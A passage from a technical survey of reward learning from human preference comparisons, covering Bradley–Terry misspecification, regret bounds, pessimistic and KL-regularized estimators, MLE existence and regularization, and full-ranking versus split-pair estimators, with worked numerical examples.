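The results so far assume that the link is correct and that the true reward is in the class or close to it. Pukdee and colleagues show that some reward fits the preferences if and only if the odds that y beats y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then log h. The odds of A over C must therefore equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The earlier win rates of 62% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 80% for A over C fail this test, because the first two odds are 1.63 and 7.33, which multiply to about 12, but the odds of A over C are only 4.

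The condition holds whenever the winner and loser in each record are drawn independently, given the prompt, from a distribution of winners and a distribution of losers. A response's reward is then the logarithm of its probability under the winner distribution divided by its probability under the loser distribution. For example, if the winner is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the rewards are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. Among records that contain A and B, A wins 71% of the time, exactly as the model predicts.

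Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between winner and loser, as when a developer creates the winner by editing the loser, is a warning sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong. But dependence alone is weak evidence. Even if annotators label random pairs exactly according to the model, the winner and loser are dependent, because each label depends on both responses. A more direct test is whether the odds multiply, meaning that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. This test requires repeated labels on at least three responses to the same prompt. When each prompt has only one pair, some reward function matches all the preference probabilities, provided they are strictly between 0 and 1. The model can then misfit only if the class of reward functions is too small, for example because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

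### The best wrong reward

If no reward in the class fits exactly, minimizing the expected log loss gives the reward with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true to the fitted preference probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues call this the projection of the preferences onto the Bradley–Terry model.

The average covers only the compared pairs, so the projection depends on which pairs annotators compare. The table shows this for the three responses above.

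| Comparisons | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 62% | 88% | 80% |
| Fit, all three pairs equally common | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Fit, 1% A–C and the rest split equally | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Fit, A–C and B–C only | 35% | 88% | 80% |

In the last row, the fit ranks B above A, although annotators prefer A. This happens whenever A–B comparisons make up less than one seventh of the data and the other two pairs are equally common. When the model is wrong, the choice of pairs therefore affects which rewards are learned as well as how fast, and skipping some pairs to save labels can reverse a ranking.

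Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection in their synthetic setting with 16 items. They first generated labels from a Bradley–Terry model with a known reward. They then changed the preference probabilities so that no reward fitted them exactly, but the known reward still fitted best. This is possible because misfits can cancel around a cycle. In the second row of the table above, the true probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are each 5.7 percentage points higher than the fitted ones, so each item's gain against one item offsets its loss against the other.

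| Comparisons | Reward error, correct model | Reward error, wrong model | Probability error, correct model | Probability error, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from the best-fitting reward, and the probability error is the average absolute error in preference probabilities. The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases, but the probability error stayed much higher under the wrong model. A reward model can therefore settle on stable rewards and still predict preferences badly. The experiment supports convergence to the best-fitting reward but not any particular rate. The number of comparisons grew by a factor of 1,024, so at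 a 1/√n rate the reward error would have fallen 32-fold, but it fell only about 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold in the two cases.

### Why a convex class helps

A fast rate around the best fit requires that every other reward in the class have a noticeably higher expected loss. Let r₀ be the best reward in the class and r any other. Curvature gives

excess log loss of r over r₀ ≥ first-order term + (γ/2) × (mean squared gap between their reward differences).

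The first-order term is the average of (fitted probability under r₀ − true probability) × (reward difference under r − reward difference under r₀). It is zero when r₀ fits exactly, but otherwise it could be negative and cancel the benefit of curvature.

A lemma in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that this can't happen in a bounded, convex class. Because the class is convex, it contains every weighted average of r₀ and r. If the first-order term were negative, moving a short way from r₀ towards r would lower the expected loss, and r₀ would not be the best fit. The term is therefore at least zero, and the mean squared gap is at most 2/γ times the excess log loss. The localised argument then works around r₀ much as it does around the truth. The MLE for a bounded linear reward approaches the best linear fit with squared error of order 1/n, even if the model is wrong. The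 noise is different, however, because the gradient at r₀ also varies with which pairs are in the sample.

Worst-case rates can be worse when the reward class isn't convex, for example when it contains only two rewards. Suppose one gives A a reward 1 higher than B, the other gives B a reward 1 higher than A, and annotators choose A 50.5% of the time. The first reward fits better, but its expected loss is only 0.01 lower. With n = 10,000 labels, the MLE picks the second about 16% of the time, and its reward difference is then 2 away from the best fit. If A's win rate is ½ + 1/(2√n), which approaches one half as n grows, the chance of picking the wrong reward stays near 16%. The worst-case reward error therefore doesn't shrink with n, and the worst-case excess loss is of order 1/√n. Adding every reward difference between −1 and 1 makes the class convex. At a 50.5% win rate, the best fit is then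 a difference of 0.02, and the MLE has a standard error of 0.02 with 10,000 labels.

Neural networks of a fixed size form a non-convex class, since the average of two networks with 64 hidden units each generally needs 128. Pukdee and colleagues prove a version of their bound that allows the true reward to lie outside the class and doesn't assume convexity, but it includes a term that more data doesn't remove. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the true preference probabilities and those of the best fit. Their proof bounds the first-order term by ε times the root-mean-square gap between the MLE's reward differences and the best fit's. In large samples, that gap is then at most 2ε/γ, which is 0.19 if ε is 0.01 and reward differences are at most 2. So even without convexity, a network class that can nearly fit the preferences gives an MLE fairly close to the best fit when reward differences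 are small. When they are large, γ is so small that the bound is too loose to be useful.

Convexity also isn't needed if r₀ has the lowest loss of all possible reward functions, including those outside the class. The first-order term is then zero, because moving from r₀ in any direction or its opposite cannot lower the loss. The lemma's conclusion therefore applies to the misspecification experiment, where the network class was not convex but the target was the best fit among all rewards.

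The best-of-N paper applies its lemma to pairs whose loser is drawn at random from the other N − 1 responses. With noise-free selection, the winner always has the higher underlying reward, so without a bound on rewards the loss keeps falling as the fitted differences grow. For a convex, bounded class, the paper shows that the best fit is close to the one for independently drawn losers, with a mean squared gap of order 1/(N − 1). But the constant contains 1/γ, and the reward differences for independent losers grow with N, reaching 8.8 at N = 16 in the earlier example. If the class allows differences up to 8.8, the bound on the mean squared gap is above 30,000, though that gap can't exceed 310. The result therefore guarantees closeness only when the bound on rewards stays fixed as N grows, but then the class eventually excludes the reward that fits the independent pairs exactly.

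## What does a reward-estimation rate imply for the decisions based on it?

Developers fit a reward in order to choose responses, but how fast the reward error falls does not determine how fast the regret of those choices falls. Regret can stay constant while the reward error falls as 1/√n. Under other conditions, regret falls faster than the reward error.

### One bad label among thousands

The greedy choice is the response with the highest fitted reward. The earlier four-response example from Zhu and colleagues shows how this choice can fail. The example has one prompt, and the true parameter is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare response 2 with response 3 once and make the other n − 1 comparisons between responses 1 and 2. The last column of the table gives a typical fit for large n when response 2 wins its single comparison with response 3.

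| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The comparisons between responses 1 and 2 estimate the second weight accurately, but only one label gives information about the first. Response 2 wins the comparison behind that label 27% of the time, although its reward is lower by 1. When it does, the log loss keeps falling as the first weight grows, so the MLE of that weight is about 1.36 instead of −1, the most that the constraint on the length of θ allows. Response 1 then has the highest estimated reward, and choosing it gives a regret of 1. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 never correct this.

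The expected regret therefore approaches 0.27 as n grows. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Their printed proof covers only n above 500, but checking n from 2 to 500 gives an expected regret of at least 0.26, so the bound holds there too.

The estimation bound holds throughout. With 10,000 comparisons and the bad label, the root-mean-square error e on the compared pairs is only about 0.03, because the error of 2.36 in the first weight affects one comparison in 10,000.

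### Scoring policies by their worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic MLE. It keeps every θ whose distance from the MLE, measured with Σ + λI, is within the error bound f from their Lemma 3.1. It then scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these parameters gives it. Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed baseline vector v. The score is

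θ̂·u − f √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u),

and the algorithm selects the policy with the highest score.

With response 3 as the baseline in the example, the square root is about √n for responses 1 and 2. This cancels the 1/√n in f, so their penalty stays large no matter how many labels are collected. The square root is about 1 for response 4. The algorithm first selects response 3, with a regret of 0.1, and switches to response 4 once f falls below about 0.1.

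The general proof is short. With high probability the true parameter is among those kept, so no policy's score exceeds its true value. The selected policy scores at least as high as the best policy. Its regret is therefore at most the amount by which the score understates the best policy, which is

2f √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u), with u now taken from the best policy.

The pessimistic MLE needs good data coverage only for the best policy, whereas the greedy choice needs it for every response whose reward the fit might overestimate. With the reward range and the best policy's coverage factor held fixed, the regret of the pessimistic MLE is of order √(d/n).

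The baseline matters because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, this is the vector for response 2, which appears in every comparison. With that baseline, responses 3 and 4 are the uncertain ones, and the algorithm selects response 1 or 2 whatever the single label is. This is consistent with the theorem, because the coverage factor is then about √n and the bound no longer shrinks as n grows. One label can't establish which pair of responses is better, so choosing response 3 as the baseline is a lucky guess.

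Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the rate when the coverage factor is at most Λ. If Λ is at least 2, d is above 6 and n is at least of order dΛ², every method has a worst-case regret of at least order Λ√(d/n). Their hard problems have d/3 prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, the first response is slightly better or worse than the second, by an amount of order Λ√(d/n). Few comparisons involve the first response, so a method can't reliably determine from the labels which of the two is better.

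### When close calls are rare

In those hard problems, the best response's lead over the runner-up shrinks as n grows, but this doesn't happen on a fixed set of prompts. Many of the leads there may be large enough that the best response still ranks first despite a moderate error in the estimated reward.

If the fit ranks b above the best response a, the true lead of a over b is at most the error in that reward difference. Greedy regret is thus at most of the same order as the root-mean-square reward error, provided that this error covers all the responses. The margin condition of Luo and colleagues improves on this by limiting how many prompts have small leads:

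share of prompts with a lead of at most t ≤ c t^(α/(1−α)).

The paper states the condition in terms of win probabilities and derives this version from it. When α = 0, the condition always holds. If there is one rival and the best response's win probability is spread evenly between ½ and 1, it holds with α = ½. As α approaches 1, the condition requires small leads to be extremely rare.

Let q be the squared reward error, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. For any threshold t, the prompts fall into two groups.

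1. On some prompts the absolute reward errors add up to at most t. A wrong choice is then possible only if the lead is at most t, and it costs at most t. This group adds at most c t^(1/(1−α)) to the regret.
2. On the other prompts the errors add up to more than t. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most of order q/t². A wrong choice costs at most the reward range, so this group adds at most order q/t².

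The two amounts are equal when t is of order q^((1−α)/(3−2α)), which gives

regret of at most order q^(1/(3−2α)).

Luo and colleagues first group the prompts by the gap in reward between the best response and the runner-up, and they treat this gap as the reward lost when the wrong response is chosen. With three or more responses, the loss can be larger, because the response with the highest estimated reward may be worse than the runner-up. Grouping the prompts by estimation error instead avoids this problem and gives the same exponent.

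However, the second step gives a looser bound than necessary. The regret from a wrong choice is at most the reward error on that prompt, so the second group adds at most order q/t. Balancing again improves the exponent to 1/(2−α). The table shows both exponents and how many times more comparisons each bound requires to cut regret tenfold if q falls as 1/n.

| α | Share of leads below t | Luo and colleagues' exponent | Comparisons | Improved exponent | Comparisons |
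|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1/3 | 1,000 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 1/2 | Order t | 1/2 | 100 | 2/3 | 32 |
| 0.9 | Order t⁹ | 0.83 | 16 | 0.91 | 13 |
| Near 1 | Almost none | Near 1 | About 10 | Near 1 | About 10 |

Both exponents allow for the largest errors falling on the prompts with the smallest leads, and regret can be lower when they don't. Suppose there are two responses, leads are uniform between 0 and 1, and every fitted difference has an independent normal error. The regret is 0.0025 if the error's standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.000025 if it is 0.01, so regret falls in proportion to q even though α is only ½. If every lead were instead 0.75 times the error's standard deviation, which is close to the worst case, the regret would be 0.017 at the larger standard deviation and 0.0017 at the smaller.

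The margin condition improves the rate for decisions but not for estimation. For a reward of smoothness s, Luo and colleagues' bound on q for deep networks falls as n^(−s/(d+2s)) and doesn't contain α. Larger leads may even make the size of the rewards harder to learn, because the labels become more predictable.

Their experiment on label quality measures only one of the two effects, the harm done by worse labels. They replaced the true win probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, then tested the fitted networks on clean data. Regret rose with the share of corrupted comparisons and varied more between runs. The true rewards stayed the same, so the leads and α did too, and the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of larger leads.

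Luo and colleagues also show that the share of prompts on which the fit chooses a wrong response is at most of order q^(α/(3−2α)). With α = ½, q = 0.0001 and constants of one, this bound is 10%, while the regret bound is 0.01. Many of the wrong choices may be nearly harmless.

### Ranking accuracy

Accuracy counts every reversed pair equally, however small the reward difference. The accuracy bound of Pukdee and colleagues, given earlier with connectivity, rests on a similar split. With M for the mean squared error of the reward differences on the target pairs, it limits the share of reversed pairs to

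(share of pairs with a true difference below k) + M/k².

The bound holds for every threshold k, so the analyst can choose the k that makes it smallest. If the first share is proportional to k for small k, that threshold and the resulting bound are both of order M^(1/3).

If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error of the differences is 0.01, the best threshold is about 0.046 and the bound guarantees 86% accuracy. If the errors are also normal and independent of the true differences, the actual accuracy is 99.2%. Like the regret bound, this bound must also hold when errors concentrate on the closest pairs.

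Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of reward differences in their synthetic setting with 16 items. For each prompt, they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that any two responses' rewards differed by at least 0.125. Networks trained on labels from the new rewards ranked pairs more accurately. The gain was largest for pairs whose original rewards were closest, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Even spacing may also have widened the overall range of rewards, so the larger minimum difference might not account for the whole gain. A developer who relies on human annotators can't make this change, because the annotators' reward differences are part of what the model has to learn.

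### Why a penalty makes the gap quadratic

The greedy choice jumps from one response to another when their fitted rewards cross. In RLHF, developers usually train a policy that can't jump in this way, because the objective penalises departures from a reference policy π_ref:

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here η is the inverse of the scale τ used earlier for direct preference optimisation, so a large η means a weak penalty. For a reward r, the best policy π_r gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)), and it achieves the value

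V(r) = (1/η) log(the sum over y of π_ref(y) exp(η r(y))).

The derivative of V with respect to r(y) is π_r(y). Let r* be the true reward and r̂ the fitted one. If the developer trains on r̂, the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable value by

V(r*) − V(r̂) − the sum over y of π_r̂(y)(r*(y) − r̂(y)).

This is the height of V at r* above its tangent at r̂. The first-order terms cancel, and by Taylor's theorem the gap equals

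(η/2) × the variance of r̂(y) − r*(y),

with y drawn from the best policy for some reward between r̂ and r*. A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards has no effect on the variance, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined.

Suppose A's true reward is 0.1 above B's but the fit puts it 0.1 below, π_ref gives each a probability of one half, and η = 1. The greedy choice is B, which loses 0.1 in reward. The penalised policy chooses A 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%, which lowers the penalised objective by 0.005. An error a tenth as large would lower that objective by about a hundredth as much.

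When the squared reward error is of order 1/n, the gap is too, and order η/ε comparisons reduce it to ε. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result, with η in place of η/2, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Earlier analyses used only the fact that the trained policy maximises the fitted objective, so their bounds on the gap were proportional to the unsquared reward error and required order 1/ε² comparisons.

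### How many comparisons the penalised objective needs

The variance is taken over responses from the trained policy or one close to it, but the compared responses may come from another source. Zhao and colleagues collect data in two rounds to handle this. Annotators first compare responses from the reference policy. The developer fits a reward to these comparisons, trains a policy on it, collects comparisons of that policy's responses, and refits the reward on all the data.

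They measure coverage by a number D². For any two rewards in the class, the squared gap between them on a single response, after removing a constant for the prompt, is at most D² times the variance of the gap under the reference policy, averaged over prompts. For linear rewards, a well-chosen reference policy makes D² of order d. Let the rewards be bounded by B, and let N be the number of rewards needed to approximate the class. Up to the confidence level, the two rounds require

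- order η²D² e^B log N comparisons in the first,
- order (η/ε) e^B log N comparisons in the second.

The first round brings the reward error on every response below 1/η. The intermediate policy's probabilities are then within a constant factor of the ones that matter for the final gap, so its responses are suitable for the second round. The coverage term D² is therefore added to the 1/ε term instead of multiplying it. With η = 1, D² = 100, ε = 0.01 and the other factors set to one, each round takes 100 comparisons, for a total of 200, whereas a bound proportional to D²/ε would require 10,000.

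Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for η above 4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N

comparisons on some problem. The first term is smaller when ε is below 1/η. The bounds thus agree in η, ε and log N once ε is small enough for the second round to dominate. They don't agree in e^B, the familiar cost of large reward differences, which appears only in the upper bound.

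The quadratic bound on the gap holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because strong convexity limits how fast the best policy can change with the reward, and this limits the curvature of V. The chi-squared penalty, for example, is 1/(2η) times the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, and it gives a gap of at most η/2 times the variance of r̂ − r* under the same policy. If annotators compare independent draws from that policy, the gap is at most ηe²/4, with no further coverage term. This bound isn't quite comparable with the Kullback–Leibler one, because the two penalties restrict the policy differently at the same η. With rewards between 0 and 1, a response's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1 + η under the chi-squared penalty and up to exp(η) under the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

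### Logarithmic regret

In online training, regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies used over T rounds. If the gap after t rounds is 1/√t, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 199. If it is 1/t, the regret is about 10, because the sum grows like log T. Logarithmic regret is therefore the online counterpart of needing 1/ε comparisons.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtain it without assuming any coverage. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the fitted reward of each response, larger where the data say less about it. With high probability the total is at least the true reward for every response. The gap is then at most η times the mean squared error of this optimistic reward under the current policy, which is also the policy that generates the next data. For a finite class of N rewards, the regret is at most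 of order

η × (eluder dimension) × log(NT/δ).

The eluder dimension measures how often new responses can still be surprising after many rounds. For linear rewards, it grows with d and only logarithmically with T. The analysis assumes the algorithm observes a noisy numerical reward for each response. According to the paper, known techniques should extend the result to comparisons, but it doesn't prove this.

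Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for learning from comparisons without an exploration bonus. In each round, annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the algorithm refits its estimate and trains the policy on the unadjusted estimate. They call this greedy sampling, but the policy remains random and does not always pick the top response. The result also covers preferences that no reward can represent, where regret is defined through a game between two policies. In simulations, the method did about as well as methods that use optimism or pessimism.

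The penalty explains why the same unadjusted estimate works here but failed in the four-response example. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability, so one misleading label can't make a response dominate if the reference policy rarely produces it. The variance of the reward error under such a policy is at most exp(η) times its variance under the reference policy, so comparisons that involve the reference policy are informative enough.

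Omitting the bonus puts a factor of exp(η) in the regret bound, where Zhao and colleagues' 2025 bound has a factor of η. These factors are 2.7 and 1 at η = 1, but about 22,000 and 10 at η = 10. Omitting the bonus is therefore well supported when the penalty is strong (small η), but the bound is not very informative when the penalty is weak (large η).

### The unpenalised reward

All these gaps compare the trained policy with the policy that maximises the penalised objective. That maximising policy doesn't always choose the response with the highest reward. In the example with A and B, it chooses B 47.5% of the time, so its average reward stays 0.0475 below A's even with unlimited data.

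To bound the loss in true reward, let p be the probability that the reference policy produces one of the best responses. Drawing only from those responses costs a penalty of log(1/p)/η. A policy within ε of the penalised optimum does at least as well as that, less ε, so its average reward is below the best by at most

ε + log(1/p)/η.

More comparisons reduce only the first term. Reducing the second term to ε as well requires η = log(1/p)/ε. The η/ε comparisons then become log(1/p)/ε², which is the slower rate again.

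With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, η must be about 690. With the other factors set to one, the second round of Zhao and colleagues' 2024 method then takes about 69,000 comparisons, and the first takes about 480,000 times D². Wu and colleagues' factor of exp(690) makes their bound too large to be useful. At this η, the 1/ε² term also determines the lower bound.

Whether this matters depends on what the penalty is for. Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that developers use it partly to preserve abilities the model acquired earlier in training. The penalised gap is the right measure if the penalty accurately reflects the harm of losing those abilities. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the fitted reward, the penalised gap can be small even when the loss in reward is large.

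In the four-response example, suppose that η = 1 and the reference policy produces responses in the same proportions as the data. With 10,000 comparisons and the bad label, the penalised gap is about 0.0001. But the reference policy almost always produces response 1 or 2 and never produces response 4, so even the best penalised policy has an average reward of −0.95, which is 1.05 below response 4's reward of 0.1.

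## Which estimator suits which conditions?

Most of the results so far concern the MLE, but a finite MLE doesn't always exist. Suppose that one of ten items has a reward 2 higher than each of the others, and annotators compare it once with each rival. It wins all nine comparisons 32% of the time, in which case its reward has no finite estimate. With five comparisons per rival, it wins them all only 0.3% of the time, but the chance is never zero. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) point out in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* that the unconstrained MLE therefore has an infinite expected squared error at every sample size.

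### When a finite MLE exists

The same problem can arise even when every item has both wins and losses. Suppose A and B each win some of their comparisons with each other, as do C and D, but A and B win every comparison against C and D. The gap between the two groups then has no finite estimate.

As Fang and colleagues recount, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite MLE exists, and is unique up to a shared constant, if and only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. We can check this by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison. The condition holds when we can follow arrows from any item to any other.

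For linear rewards, let z be the winner's features minus the loser's. Chardon and colleagues explain that, when the feature differences span all d dimensions, a finite MLE exists unless some nonzero θ has θ·z ≥ 0 for every comparison. Such a θ linearly separates the labels, and a linear program can check whether one exists. Ford's condition is a special case, because if a group of items never loses to the rest, the θ that equals 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere separates the labels.

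Separation is common when there are many features. If the n feature differences are linearly independent, then for any set of labels, some θ fits them all. A reward with 4,096 features therefore typically has no finite MLE when there are fewer than 4,096 comparisons. Even if annotators label at random, the chance of separation is one half at 8,192 comparisons, by a 1965 result of Thomas Cover. More predictable labels make separation more likely.

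### Norm bound, ridge penalty or early stopping

A norm bound limits the size of the rewards or of θ, as in the standard error bound of Zhu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues measure the bias that the limit adds when annotators compare every pair of d items k times and the true rewards lie between −B and B. If the analyst limits the fitted rewards to exactly this range, the worst bias in a single reward is at least of order 1/√(dk), as large as its random error. With any fixed limit above B, the bias falls to order 1/(dk), up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, the squared error summed over items is of order 1/k, the best possible rate.

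The bias arises because the limit cuts off overestimates but not underestimates. For one pair with a true reward difference of 2 and 100 labels, the average estimate is 0.11 too low with a limit of 2 on the difference. With a limit of 3, it is 0.04 too high, because the MLE tends to overestimate large differences. The root-mean-square error still rises from 0.19 to 0.32, since a limit that happens to equal the true difference is very informative. In their simulations with ten items, widening the limit changed the squared error little in most cases. The largest increase came when half the rewards were at each end of the range.

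They recommend setting the limit B generously, because analysts rarely know the true range and a limit that is too tight causes substantial bias. A wider limit lowers γ, which weakens the standard guarantee, but a limit that the fit never reaches doesn't change the estimate.

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)|θ|² to the average log loss, so the penalised loss always has a single, finite minimum. This λ is different from the one in the standard error bound. The penalty raises the fitted model's log loss above the minimum by at most λB²/2, so the earlier result for approximate minimisation applies if the fit also respects the norm bound. The error bound becomes 2s/γ + B√(λ/γ), where s measures the gradient at the truth. The rate stays the same if λ is at most of order d/(γnB²).

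For separate items, *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a regularised MLE identifies the top K items exactly with the fewest comparisons possible, up to a constant factor. The result assumes randomly sampled pairs and a fixed reward range. The proof bounds the error in each item's reward, not just the average error.

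Ridge pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly where the labels carry little information. For a single pair with unlimited labels and λ = 0.001, it reduces a reward difference of 2 by 1% and a difference of 5 by 10%. If feature differences are normally distributed with identity covariance, the shrinkage affects only the length of θ. With unlimited data and the same λ, a true length of 10 becomes 6.8, but the ordering of responses stays correct. Ridge therefore suits an analyst who cares more about ranking than about the size of the rewards.

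Early stopping limits the number of training steps instead. Gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and repeatedly moves a small step η against the gradient of the loss. On separated labels, θ grows without limit if training never stops. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent for normally distributed features and a correct logistic model. Without stopping, the expected log loss goes to infinity. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess log loss is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for d features of equal variance and a fixed reward scale.

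Their results also cover problems with more features than comparisons. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i² and θ₀ has finite length, the excess log loss is at most of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. In one class of such problems, they show that any θ that fits every training label has a ranking accuracy at least order 1/√(log n) below the best possible. Going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only halves this bound, whereas early stopping can reach a target error with a number of comparisons polynomial in the inverse of that error.

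The stopping rule in these theorems can't be used in practice because it depends on the true parameter, which the analyst doesn't know. The rule ends training when the training loss falls below that of a target built from this parameter. The natural substitute is to use held-out comparisons to decide when to stop, but the theorems don't cover that choice.

Wu and colleagues also show that t steps of gradient descent act somewhat like a ridge penalty with λ = 1/(ηt). The two estimates point at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.59 and 3.4. The match is loose, because a 45-degree error reverses a quarter of pairs when feature differences are normal. The biases can also differ. For a single pair with a true difference of 5 and unlimited labels, ridge with λ = 0.001 gives 4.48, but gradient descent with ηt = 1,000 gives almost exactly 5.

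| Remedy | Guarantee | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Reward-difference error of order √(d/n) | Towards zero near the limit; small if the limit is generous |
| Ridge penalty | Same rate for small λ; exact top-K identification for separate items | Towards zero, mostly where labels are uninformative |
| Early stopping | Excess log loss of order d/n with an ideal stopping time | Towards zero in directions that training hasn't yet fitted |

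None of these remedies recovers missing information. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with C, ridge estimates a reward difference of 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and 5.2 with λ = 0.001. The analyst's choice of λ determines the estimate, as the choice of bound does when the norm is bounded.

### Full rankings or split pairs

Annotators sometimes rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, choosing each response with probability proportional to exp(reward). If responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the probability of the order A, B, C is 0.59 × 0.88, or 52%.

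The full-ranking MLE maximises the probability of the observed rankings under this model. A simpler estimator, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT language model, splits each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent. The pairs are in fact dependent, because if a ranking places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C.

Splitting works anyway because each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gradient of the split loss still has mean zero at the true parameter. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, give another explanation for items with separate rewards. The split estimator chooses rewards that make each item's expected average rank equal the observed one. Han and Xu prove that both estimators exist and that the largest error in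 any item's reward goes to zero as the number of items grows, given bounded rewards, rankings of bounded size and a sufficiently well-connected comparison graph.

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both estimators for linear rewards. Here n is the number of rankings and Σ averages over all the pairs in them. With high probability, up to a constant, √(Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ) is at most

- √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) for the full-ranking MLE, with γ = exp(−4LB),
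- √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) for the split estimator, with γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)).

With K = 9, LB = 1 and λ = 0, the split estimator's bound is about 460 times smaller than the full-ranking estimator's. This gap may overstate the split estimator's advantage, because the authors consider the full-ranking analysis loose, and their appendix shows why. Both proofs allow the squared gradient to be of order K⁴d/n. The split proof includes the curvature of all K(K − 1)/2 pair losses, which cancels the K⁴. The full-ranking proof includes only about as much curvature as a single comparison provides, although a ranking contains K − 1 successive choices.

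The proof's bound is loose when all rewards are equal. In that case, the expected squared gradient of the full-ranking loss, measured with Σ⁻¹, is d(K − h)/(2n), where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For K = 9 this is 3.1d/n, while K⁴ is 6,561. The curvature also grows roughly in proportion to K. The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed to match the large-sample accuracy of one ranking.

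| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth, full-ranking MLE | Worth, split estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Both estimators improve as K grows, and the full-ranking MLE is slightly better. Its advantage in variance is 6% for four options and 14% for nine, and approaches a third for very long rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that the full-ranking MLE is asymptotically more efficient for unequal rewards too. In their simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4.

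Treating the split pairs as independent also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. With equal rewards, the usual formula understates the variance by a factor of (K + 1)/3, so for nine options the standard errors should be 1.8 times larger. An analyst can correct this by estimating the gradient's variance across rankings instead of across pairs.

These comparisons all assume the Plackett–Luce model, but splitting rankings into pairs can still work when that model is wrong. For example, annotators might rank from the bottom up, repeatedly rejecting one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to exp(−reward). Every pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the split estimator converges to the true rewards. The full-ranking MLE generally does not, because the probabilities of whole rankings differ from those under Plackett–Luce. With only a few responses per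 prompt, this robustness is worth the small loss of efficiency from splitting.

Computation matters less to the choice of estimator than it may seem. Han and Xu avoided the full-ranking MLE for horse races with up to 14 runners because calculating its theoretical variance requires a sum over all possible orders, about 87 billion for the largest races, but fitting the rewards requires only the observed orders.

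### Ratings or rating differences

When annotators or automatic scorers give each response a numerical rating, a developer can fit the reward to the ratings directly or to the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches with squared loss in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that each rating is the sum of a reward in the fitted class, an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The prompt term doesn't affect which response is best.

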